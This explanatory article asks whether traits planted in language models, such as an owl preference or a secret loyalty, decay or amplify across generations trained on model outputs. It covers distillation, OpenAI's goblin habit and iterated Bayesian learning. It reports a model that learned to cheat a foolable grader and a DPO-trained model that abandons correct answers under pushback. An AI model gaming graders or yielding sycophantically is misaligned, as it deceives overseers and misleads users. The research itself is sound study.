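# Do planted traits fade or grow when AI models train on earlier models' outputs?

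## Training lineages and the three possible outcomes

A training lineage is a chain of AI models in which each model learns from data that the previous one produced. Each round of producing data and training the next model on it is called a generation. The models here are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text and that developers then train to act as assistants. Early language models learned almost entirely from text that people wrote, but developers now add a growing amount of synthetic data, which is training data written by a model.

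Training on a model's text passes on its habits as well as its skills. A planted trait is a narrow tendency that someone deliberately put into the first model of a lineage, such as a fondness for owls, a superstitious persona or loyalty to a person or group. From one generation to the next, the trait can grow stronger (amplification), stay about level (persistence) or weaken (decay). Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) sort their experiments the same way in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, but they call persistence "maintenance".

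### How one model's text reaches another

The most direct route is distillation, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines as training a less capable model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the student can either match the teacher's predicted probabilities or train on text that the teacher wrote. The second method is simple. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which developers keep the prompts of an existing dataset and replace the original answers with the teacher's. Leading laboratories routinely use distillation to make their smaller, cheaper models. A lineage can also extend from one company's models to another's without permission. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect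 more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Developers also generate synthetic text to fill particular gaps in a training set, such as instructions with worked answers. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, write out step-by-step reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), they then ran Python programs to check the answers to one set of problems and kept only the correct ones. This is an example of selection, which means keeping or rewarding some outputs over others before training on them.

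Companies with closed models disclose less. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists synthetic data from other models among the training sources of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) states that some of the synthetic data for the earlier Claude Opus 5 came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Neither document gives the synthetic share, so an outsider could not reconstruct these models' lineage, let alone test every ancestor.

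Models can also train on earlier models' outputs without anyone planning it, because developers collect web pages by the billion and models wrote some of those pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After correcting for the errors of AI-text detectors, they estimated that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. The estimate was 27.5 percent for the least connected sites and 11.6 percent for the most central ones. These figures count pages, not words, and developers filter what they collect, so 24 percent can't be read as the synthetic share of any training set. Web text also mixes the work of many models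 with the work of people. A trait that only one of those models has will therefore undergo dilution, which is decay caused by mixing a trait's examples with data that lack it.

### Imitation, preference and reward

The training method affects what the next model learns from such data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further to imitate example responses. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make each word of an example more probable given the prompt and the words before it. The procedure is the same whether a person or a model wrote the example.

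Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, measured against a reference copy of the model. A setting called β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that reference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so selection among the model's own outputs is part of the method.

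Models now also do much of the work of producing preference pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) notes that open training recipes relied heavily on strong models such as GPT-4o for this work. It proposes a cheaper method, in which the chosen response comes from a somewhat better model and the rejected one from a worse model, and the student learns from the difference in quality. Half of Olmo 3's preference pairs use this method, with chosen responses from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

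As a side effect, this made the model more likely to give up a correct answer when the user pushed back. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 multiple-choice questions to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which first answered all of them correctly, and then challenged each answer with 11 different prompts. The model gave in 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent after DPO. The preference data held no examples of giving in. Only 11 of some 260,000 pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was generally right to ask for a change. The increase came from the contrast between the two teachers, since Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on those teachers' pairs, so that the small model's responses became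 the chosen ones, the rate dropped to 0.6 percent.

Plain SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of the increase. So the same text can pass on a habit strongly or weakly depending on the training method, and people may not be able to predict the effect by reading the text. However, nobody planted this habit, and the experiment covers only one generation, so it doesn't show what would happen in later rounds.

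### What carries over from one generation to the next

Another design choice is which model each generation starts from. In a restarted chain, every generation trains from the same original model, so the trait can travel only through the data. In a continued chain, every generation trains from its predecessor's weights, so changes can build up in the model itself. Roe and colleagues ran both kinds. Their SFT loop restarts, computing each new model as fine-tune(M₀, D), where M₀ is the original model and D is the data generated by the previous generation. Their main DPO loop starts each round from the latest model. It takes the chosen responses from that model and the rejected ones from M₀, so every round pushes the weights further from M₀.

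In a restarted chain, each student has to learn the trait again from text, and any part of it that the text doesn't convey is lost. In a continued chain, the student starts each round with the trait already in its weights, so even data that barely express the trait may preserve or slightly strengthen it.

Real practice has elements of both. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that they knew of no leading model, from GPT-2 through DeepSeek's V3, that had been trained from its predecessor's weights. A model trained from scratch resembles a link in a restarted chain, except that the starting point also changes between generations. But Roe and colleagues point out that providers often update deployed models on fresh preference data from users, and those updates form a continued chain within one product.

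The other choice is whether to keep old data. Under replacement, each generation trains only on the newest model's outputs. Under accumulation, each model trains on a growing pool of human text and all the synthetic text generated so far. Schaeffer and colleagues call replacement highly unrealistic, because earlier data stay on the internet after a model is trained. They consider accumulation more realistic, and perhaps even more so when each model trains on only a sample of the growing pool.

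The choice between replacement and accumulation determines the human share, the fraction of a generation's training data that people wrote. Replacement cuts it to zero at once. If every generation adds as much text as the original human corpus held, accumulation lowers it to a half, then a third, then a quarter, approaching zero without reaching it. Much of the theory here comes from work on model collapse, the general loss of quality and variety in models that train on model output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows for simple linear models that error grows in proportion to the number of generations under replacement and stays below a fixed ceiling under accumulation. A planted trait differs from general error because accumulation preserves both the human text that dilutes the trait and the output of the model in which somebody planted it.

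### Measuring a trait

Showing that a trait decayed requires measuring its strength in each generation. The retention factor is the trait's strength in one generation divided by its strength in the previous one, so a factor of 0.9 means that the trait loses a tenth of its strength at each step.

The simplest way to measure a planted trait is to count words. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for owls in a small open model, asked each descendant 20 questions that called for choosing an animal, and counted the responses that mentioned an owl. The model without the planted preference never mentioned one in 300 responses. Because a response can mention an owl without expressing a preference for it, they had a person check 340 of the keyword verdicts, and that person agreed with all of them. Keyword counting doesn't suit a trait like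 misanthropy, which has no single word that identifies it.

For such traits, researchers use a judge, a second language model that reads and scores each response. Roe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate responses from 1 to 100. Because these scores vary from run to run and the test used only 12 questions per trait, they counted a run as amplification only if the score rose at least 15 points above the seeded model's score in the fourth cycle or later. Judge scores are also hard to compare as percentages, because a model without the planted trait still gets a score. If an ordinary model scores 20 for sycophancy and a lineage falls from 60 to 40, the raw score drops by a third, but the planted part, measured as the excess over 20, drops by half.

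Researchers can also look for a trait in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to producing the next word. Vo and colleagues compared the activations of their planted models with the original model's on the same prompts, took the average difference as a direction, and measured how far each descendant had moved along it. This probe can detect a tendency that never appears in the output. But it requires access to the planted models, which someone checking a suspicious model for an unknown trait would not have.

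Different measures of a trait can give opposite results. Every generation in the owl experiment trained with the same system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation. When Vo and colleagues removed that prompt and questioned the tenth generation, none of the 180 responses mentioned an owl, yet the probe still read positive on all 20 questions. Their simplest explanation is that expression of the trait had come to depend on the training setting. Keyword rates and judge scores measure what a model writes under test conditions, so a zero on either does not establish that the trait is gone.

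### A linear illustration

Some arithmetic shows how these pieces interact. What follows is an illustration and not a finding, and nobody should read the numbers as forecasts. Let x(t) be the strength of the trait in generation t, say the fraction of responses that show it. Let a be the synthetic share of the training data, which makes 1 − a the human share. Let r be the retention factor on purely synthetic data, and b the rate at which the trait occurs in human text. Then:

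x(t+1) = a·r·x(t) + (1 − a)·b

The first term is what the new model inherits from its predecessor's text, and the second is what it gets from people. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes each round's training data as a similar weighted mix of human text and model output. The version here follows a single trait through that mix. The factor r covers the training method, any selection, and the learner's prior, meaning what the learner tends to believe or produce before it sees the data.

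A lineage settles when a further generation changes nothing, so set x(t+1) and x(t) both equal to x*. This gives x* = a·r·x* + (1 − a)·b. Moving the first term to the left gives x*(1 − a·r) = (1 − a)·b, and so:

x* = (1 − a)·b / (1 − a·r), provided that a·r is below 1

The distance from x* shrinks by a factor of a·r in each generation. The starting strength does not appear in the formula, so in this model, planting the trait more firmly delays the outcome but does not change it.

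If r = 0.95 and there is no human text (a = 1), the trait shrinks by 5 percent per generation and halves in about 13.5 generations, since 0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5. If people write half the data and the trait never occurs in human text (b = 0), the multiplier drops to 0.475, so the trait more than halves in a single generation. With these values, dilution reduces the trait far more than imperfect copying does.

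If r is 1.3, each round of purely synthetic training strengthens the trait by 30 percent. The trait keeps growing unless a·r falls below 1, which requires a human share above 1 − 1/1.3, or about 23 percent. Even with a human share of 30 percent, the formula gives x* = 3.3·b, so the trait would level off at more than three times its frequency in human writing.

This picture leaves out several things, most obviously saturation. A trait cannot appear in more than 100 percent of responses, so growth has to slow. If raters keep responses with the trait 30 percent more often than responses without it, selection multiplies the trait's share of responses by nearly 1.3 while the trait is rare. Once half of all responses show it, the same selection raises its share only to about 57 percent, a factor of 1.13.

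The equation also has no thresholds. It makes every effect proportional to a share of the data, but a trait may need a minimum number of examples to take hold. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites evidence that about 250 documents install a rare behavior in models of both 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models are trained on twenty times as much data. If planted traits work this way, a share of human data that seems high enough could offer less protection than the equation suggests.

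The equation also leaves out chance. Gilestro calculates that a batch of ten thousand samples has only a 63 percent probability of including something that occurs once in ten thousand. A rare trait can therefore drop out of a lineage if one batch happens to miss it, whereas in the equation it shrinks smoothly forever.

The value of r can also change along a lineage. In the owl experiment, the keyword rate kept an average of 86 percent of its value per step between generations one and five, and 93 percent between five and ten. At generation one, 56 percent of responses mentioned an owl. If the early retention rate had continued, 14 percent would have done so at generation ten, but Vo and colleagues observed 21 percent. The probe gave higher retention factors for the same models, 0.955 and then 0.985, so r depends on how the trait is measured as well as on the lineage.

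Finally, the equation assumes that only the latest model supplies synthetic text. If synthetic text from every model accumulates in equal batches instead, again with r = 0.95 and no human data, about 85 percent of the trait remains after 14 generations. Only 49 percent would remain if each model's text replaced the previous model's. The trait fades more slowly with accumulation because the planted model's output stays in the training pool.

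The outcome matters most if the planted trait is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve some person or group, because an attacker needs access to only one model to plant it. If the loyalty decays, the damage stays with that model and its nearest descendants. Roe and colleagues raise the possibility that planted traits in general persist or amplify. If a secret loyalty did so, it could reach models that the attacker never touched.

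## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

OpenAI's GPT-5 models are the best-documented case of a habit growing from one commercial release to the next. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, they used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. The main source is *Where the goblins came from*, which OpenAI published on 29 April 2026 after searching its training data, reward signals and user traffic. Because the habit wasn't planted, nobody chose its starting strength or kept a control model without it.

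### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. These are relative changes, so the words could still have been rare, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time. Wu and colleagues point out that longer responses give any expression more chances to appear, so an increase in typical length could account for part of such a rise.

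A larger increase came with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reported that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personalities, which are optional settings that change the model's system prompt. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports from OpenAI's chart that, compared with GPT-5.2, goblin mentions rose by 3,881 percent under the Nerdy personality, 737 percent under Quirky and 265 percent under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional.

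In the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The part that OpenAI published does not mention creatures. Yet Nerdy responses made up only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and contained 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in them as in other responses (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is a good argument about the concentration in Nerdy responses, but the third of mentions that came from other responses needs a separate explanation.

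### How a reward for style turned into a habit

OpenAI suspected that the habit came from the reinforcement learning that taught its models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. OpenAI found that this reward scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

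That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much mentioning goblins raised a response's score. It also doesn't show whether the reward favored the word itself or only the playful answers in which it tended to appear, since the comparison was between responses to the same task, which can still differ in playfulness. The distinction hardly affects what the model learns, because training strengthens whatever the high-scoring responses have in common.

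OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could carry such a habit from model to model:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the responses that score well happen to contain a goblin. The score applies to the whole response, so training makes the goblin more likely along with everything else in it.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in its rollouts, the responses it writes during training.
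4. Developers reuse some of those rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. The model that learns from these examples imitates the goblins along with the rest and mentions them more readily.

If the same reward then applies to that model, more of its responses can earn the bonus, and the loop repeats from a higher level. Even a small advantage per response can add up over repeated rounds.

Direct evidence supports the step that involves data. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". A further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

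### Why the habit appeared without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit spread to responses without the prompt, it tracked creature words during training, with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though the rates themselves could have differed. With invented numbers, for example, mentions might triple from 3 to 9 per hundred responses with the prompt and from 3 to 9 per ten thousand without it.

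All the personalities share one set of weights, so training under one personality's prompt can change the answers under all of them. OpenAI concluded that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training by transfer. The parallel rise is consistent with this, but any other influence that raised creature words throughout the same training could also explain it. In deployed models, however, the growth differed widely between personalities. By PC Gamer's percentages, it was 40-fold under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but less than fourfold under Friendly.

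Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of spread in small open models. They gave Qwen3-4B the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and an instruction to mention a goblin in every answer, then had it answer ordinary user prompts. They kept only the answers that mentioned one and trained models on them with supervised fine-tuning. In some runs every training example had a persona prompt, in others none had a system prompt, and in others the model was trained both ways in turn. The table gives the share of responses that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three persona prompts.

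| Training on goblin answers | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Persona training alone hardly spread. After earlier goblin training without a prompt, the same persona training raised the goblin rate outside the persona from 46.4 to 68.0 percent. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the character an assistant model adopts when it has no special instructions. In their account, training that changes the default affects behavior everywhere, but the effects of training under a very different persona stay within that persona. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviors, they found that a behavior tended to stay more confined the further its training prompt moved the model's activations from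 the default, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

If the same holds for much larger models, reused data may have mattered a lot. SFT examples that contained goblins but not the Nerdy prompt would have worked like the training without a system prompt, putting the habit into the default persona and making the effects of later Nerdy training spread more easily. OpenAI does not say which prompts accompanied its SFT examples, so this is a guess.

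Reinforcement learning can also spread a behavior to other prompts without any reuse of data. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could fool, using a prompt that described the model as an expert Python programmer. After training, the model cheated in 49.8 percent of its responses under that prompt and 53.6 percent under one that told it not to cheat. But a programmer prompt is probably closer to the model's default than a nerdy mentor prompt is, and cheating on a test is a different sort of behavior from overusing a favorite word.

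### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered training data that contained them. Retiring the personality removed a prompt without changing the model's weights, but it worked immediately. OpenAI attributes a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking's goblin mentions to the retirement, which is plausible because the personality had produced two thirds of them. The changes to the reward and the data could help only models trained afterwards.

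GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. Although it never launched with a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions for GPT-5.5 but not in the instructions for earlier models in the same file. The ban also suppressed the habit without removing it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for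 users who wanted the creatures back.

Some confirmation of the habit comes from outside OpenAI. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an online post that predates OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena, a service that had plotted creature words across GPT models in its own traffic. Arena said the habit was real and its own setup had no instruction against it. The post's author then spent about an hour trying to provoke the habit with short questions and mostly failed. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2, an earlier model, answered "goblin" five times.

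The author took these results as evidence against an effect of human feedback in training, and leaned towards explaining the habit as a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out. OpenAI later attributed the habit to a training reward. The questions were a poor test because the habit consists of metaphors, and a one-word answer has no room for one. The samples were also small, so a model that never mentions a goblin in ten responses could still have a true rate as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

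Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that developers could apply during training, a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers when there is no system prompt. They tried it on goblin training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which otherwise spreads the habit widely to other prompts. The goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 50.5 to 6.1 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. It did not fall under the training prompt, so the method confines the habit without removing it. The method also requires a clean original model, which a developer several generations into a lineage may no longer have.

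### Reward or data?

GPT-5.5 could have picked up the habit in several ways. Its SFT data contained goblins. The Nerdy reward may have been active during part of its training, which began before anyone knew about the problem. OpenAI does not say whether it built GPT-5.5 on the weights of an earlier GPT-5 model, but if it did, GPT-5.5 would have started out with the habit. Human text may also have contributed. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* noted that technical writers once commonly called mysterious faults "gremlins".

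To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with only the reward, only the reused data, both, or neither, and it reports no such experiment. It does show that the habit grew over several releases, that a reward favored it, and that training data contained it. The evidence for the reward is somewhat stronger, because the audit found that the reward tended to score responses with creature words higher, whereas OpenAI reports no measurement of the reused data's effect.

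In terms of the linear illustration, the goblin habit had a retention factor above 1. But the reward could have caused all of the growth, with the data passing on the habit at a factor of 1 or less.

The case is therefore limited evidence about a secret loyalty, which would get no such help unless some reward happened to favor it. A loyalty would also be much harder to find. Users and employees noticed the goblins by reading answers, and a keyword search located them in the training data. Even so, about four months passed between the first count and the retirement of the Nerdy personality, and a filter for "goblin" alone would have missed the raccoons and pigeons. If a loyalty showed only when a certain person or topic came up, there would be no word to count, and users might never complain.

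### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI's explanation covers models only up to GPT-5.5, and published goblin counts for later models are hard to find. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on verbal tics up to 1 October 2026, when OpenAI already offered GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They found few comparable measurements for any developer's newest models, and their discussion of OpenAI's models does not mention goblins. They describe a September note in which OpenAI addressed stock terminology and awkward phrasing in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, with side-by-side examples but no overall rate. The user complaints they collected about Astra concern dense wording and repeated explanations.

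A successful cleanup of the reward and the data would explain the lack of goblin complaints in that review, but an instruction in the prompt that still suppressed the habit, as in Codex, would explain it equally well. Counting creature words in the newer models' answers without any such instruction would help distinguish the two.

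## Chains of Bayesian learners and the pull towards the prior

A reward favoured OpenAI's goblins, so their growth can't show what copying alone does to a trait. Cognitive scientists have a theory of copying alone, called iterated learning, in which each learner learns from data that an earlier learner produced. The theory began as an account of how languages change when every speaker learns from people who were once learners themselves, but its mathematics does not require the learners to be human.

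Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens when every learner follows Bayes' rule. Such a learner has a set of hypotheses about where its data come from. Before it sees any data, it gives each hypothesis h a probability P(h), which is its prior. After seeing data d, it computes a new probability for each hypothesis, the posterior:

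P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d | h) is the probability that a learner who holds h would produce d, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The learner settles on one hypothesis and produces new data from it. The next learner starts with the same prior and sees only those data. In language-model terms, this is a restarted chain with no human text.

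Griffiths and Kalish treat the prior as the sum of everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to learn, including memory limits and the biases of the learning algorithm, so it need not be an innate belief. They suggest reading it as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs to adopt a hypothesis. For a language model, the prior would include the network's design, the training procedure and whatever the original model had already learned from its text.

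### Why sampling leads to the prior

A learner needs a rule for choosing a hypothesis from its posterior. One rule is to sample, so that a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 70 percent is chosen 70 percent of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that in a chain of learners that sample, the distribution of chosen hypotheses converges to the prior.

Suppose that at some point in the chain, the probability that a learner holds h is exactly P(h), for every h. The probability that this learner produces data d is then P(d), by the definition above. The next learner sees d with that probability and chooses h with probability P(h | d), so its overall probability of holding h is:

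Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h)

Both sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by P(d). The second step works because the probabilities of all the data that a learner holding h might produce add up to 1. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there.

Each learner's choice depends only on the learner just before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain. It also approaches the same stable distribution from every starting point, provided that it can move from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't cycle between them. Intuitively, the starting point loses its influence because the first learner's data enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every generation.

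Forgetting requires that learners sometimes make mistakes or that different hypotheses can produce the same data. Otherwise, every learner identifies its predecessor's hypothesis with certainty, and the hypothesis never changes along the chain.

### A trait with a prior of 10 percent

A small example shows how fast a chain moves towards the prior. Suppose a learner either has a trait or lacks it, and the prior probability of having it is 0.1. Each learner sees one observation from its predecessor. A learner with the trait shows it 95 percent of the time, and a learner without it appears to show it 5 percent of the time.

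A learner that sees the trait gives it a posterior of (0.95 · 0.1) / (0.95 · 0.1 + 0.05 · 0.9), or about 0.679. A learner that doesn't see it gives it about 0.006. The successor of a learner with the trait therefore has the trait with probability 0.95 · 0.679 + 0.05 · 0.006 ≈ 0.645. For the successor of a learner without the trait, the probability is 0.05 · 0.679 + 0.95 · 0.006 ≈ 0.039.

If x(t) is the probability of the trait in generation t, these two numbers give x(t+1) = 0.039 + 0.605·x(t), which is the same as:

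x(t+1) − 0.1 = 0.605 · (x(t) − 0.1)

The excess over the prior is multiplied by about 0.61 each generation. If the first learner certainly has a trait, the probability that a later learner has it falls to 65 percent after one generation, 43 after two, 30 after three, 22 after four and 17 after five, and it approaches the prior of 10 percent.

This equation has the same form as the linear illustration, with the prior in place of the human text. Each learner behaves as if about 39 percent of its data came from its own prior. The raw retention factor rises from 0.65 in the first step to 0.78 in the fifth, although the learners themselves don't change. A rising retention factor therefore doesn't prove that a trait is becoming entrenched, because the factor also rises when a trait nears an ordinary background level. But that can't explain the rise in the owl experiment, where the background level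 was zero.

More data slows the forgetting a great deal. With three observations per generation instead of one, the factor is 0.94, and the trait is still at 77 percent after five generations. With five observations, the factor is 0.99, and the excess takes about 75 generations to halve. Noise in the observations matters just as much. If it is 40 percent instead of 5, a single observation gives almost no information about the trait, and the factor drops to 0.015.

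### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

Another rule is to always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish found that under this rule, the outcome depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as on the prior.

In the example with one observation, a maximizer that sees the trait adopts it, because the trait's posterior probability, 0.679, is more than a half, and one that doesn't see it does not. The prior never changes the decision, so each learner copies what it saw. Noise flips the observation 5 percent of the time in either direction, so the chain drifts towards an even split despite the prior's nine-to-one bias against the trait.

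If the prior is 0.01, the posterior after seeing the trait is only 0.16, so the learner rejects the trait whatever it sees, and the trait disappears in one step.

With two observations, those that disagree cancel out, and the learner follows its prior and rejects the trait. It therefore adopts the trait only if both observations show it, which happens with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90 after a trait-holder and 0.05² = 0.0025 after a learner without it. In the long run, 2.5 percent of learners have the trait. The table gives the probability of the trait in a chain whose first learner has it.

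| Learners and prior | One observation: after 5 generations | One observation: long run | Two observations: after 5 generations | Two observations: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samplers, 10% | 17% | 10% | 57% | 10% |
| Samplers, 1% | 1% | 1% | 18% | 1% |
| Maximizers, 10% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 2.5% |
| Maximizers, 1% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 2.5% |

The 2.5 percent figure holds for any prior between about 0.3 and 50 percent. Even maximizers with a prior of 49 percent, who are almost indifferent, would end up nearly free of the trait, because a slight preference settles every tie the same way. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, concluded that, in general, transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universals. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* adds that the strength of a learner's bias may therefore be unrelated to the strength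 of the pattern it leaves in languages. For a lineage of maximizers, knowing which way the original model leans would help predict the direction of change but not the final level.

### Chains of people

Psychologists have tested the theorem on 288 undergraduates, arranged in 32 chains of nine. Each participant studied 50 pairs of bars to learn to predict the height of one from the width of the other, then answered test questions. Those answers became the next participant's training examples. The pairs shown to the first participant in each chain followed a rising line, a falling line or a U-shaped curve, or were random. Earlier work had shown that people expect such quantities to rise together in a straight line.

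Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains had converged on the rising line. Eight of them had started there, so the better evidence of convergence is that 20 of the other 24 reached it. Three chains settled on a falling line and one never settled. These exceptions are consistent with a prior that favors rising lines but gives falling ones some probability, though nine generations are too few to determine that prior exactly.

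Other experiments also show small biases adding up. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes chains in which adults passed on a miniature language containing unpredictable variation. Each adult had only a weak bias against the variation, yet the variation gradually disappeared. This result doesn't show whether people sample or maximize, because a chain of samplers also ends up at the prior, even when each sampler has so much data that its prior has little visible effect in any one generation.

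### Extending the theory to language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, treating the models as maximizers. In their version, each generation imitates its predecessor's data, goes through an interaction phase in which a task or feedback rules out unsuitable hypotheses, and then produces data for the next. They argue that after enough generations the models become certain of a single hypothesis, at a peak of the prior among those not ruled out, so a bias in the prior grows unless feedback blocks it.

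The argument assumes that all generations share one prior, that learning amounts to Bayesian updating, that the feedback either removes a hypothesis or leaves it unchanged, and that each generation sees enough examples. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that practical training methods break some of these assumptions, but they expect the general trend to hold. Their conclusion is also stronger than the two-hypothesis example supports, because maximizers who see one noisy observation end at 50 percent, not at certainty. Larger batches reduce that noise, but they note that very large batches slow the chain down because the data outweigh the prior in every generation.

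Most of Ren and colleagues' experiments use in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In one, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B had to infer which of five objects switch on a light. Each model proposed a rule, wrote new examples from it and passed them on. The models' uncertainty among the 243 possible rules fell almost to zero. Ren and colleagues then created a bias by naming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the true rule, the models became nearly certain that the screen was "off" at five of six strengths of the bias. Stronger evidence limited the effect of the bias.

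Every generation received that instruction, so the bias was part of the shared prior. The experiment shows a shared bias growing along a chain, but it does not show that a trait planted only in the first model would survive.

An experiment on acronyms comes closer to ordinary synthetic data. A model read 20 acronyms with their expansions and wrote 20 more, which served as examples for the next round. Language models favor common words, and acronyms that spell common words became more frequent over the rounds. When they made up 20 percent of the first set, their share rose to about 94 percent, and when they made up 10 percent, it rose to 44 percent. Passing on only the less common acronyms kept the final shares at 25 and 22 percent, respectively.

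Ren and colleagues also trained a model's weights, in a continued chain. In each round, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters wrote several responses to each prompt, another model ranked them for helpfulness, and the researchers used DPO to train Llama on the best and worst. Responses grew longer from round to round, and telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers restrained the growth. Ren and colleagues interpret this as repeated training amplifying a bias in the prior. But the ranking model may have favored long answers, in which case its selection of responses caused the growth.

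### Ten generations with three kinds of filter

A closer test of the theory needs to train the model's weights and restart from the original model in each generation. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran such a test on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the ones they kept. In one condition they kept every passage, in another a random 70 percent, and in a third the 70 percent that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored highest on whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, find it consistent and summarize it faithfully. They repeated each condition with five random seeds.

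Guo and colleagues measured the structure of the language and planted no trait. One measure was the share of regular verb forms, such as "wringed" for "wrung". Another, systematicity, was the correlation between how similar two sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in form. They also tested how accurately the models interpreted new combinations of familiar elements. These are the results for LLaMA-2:

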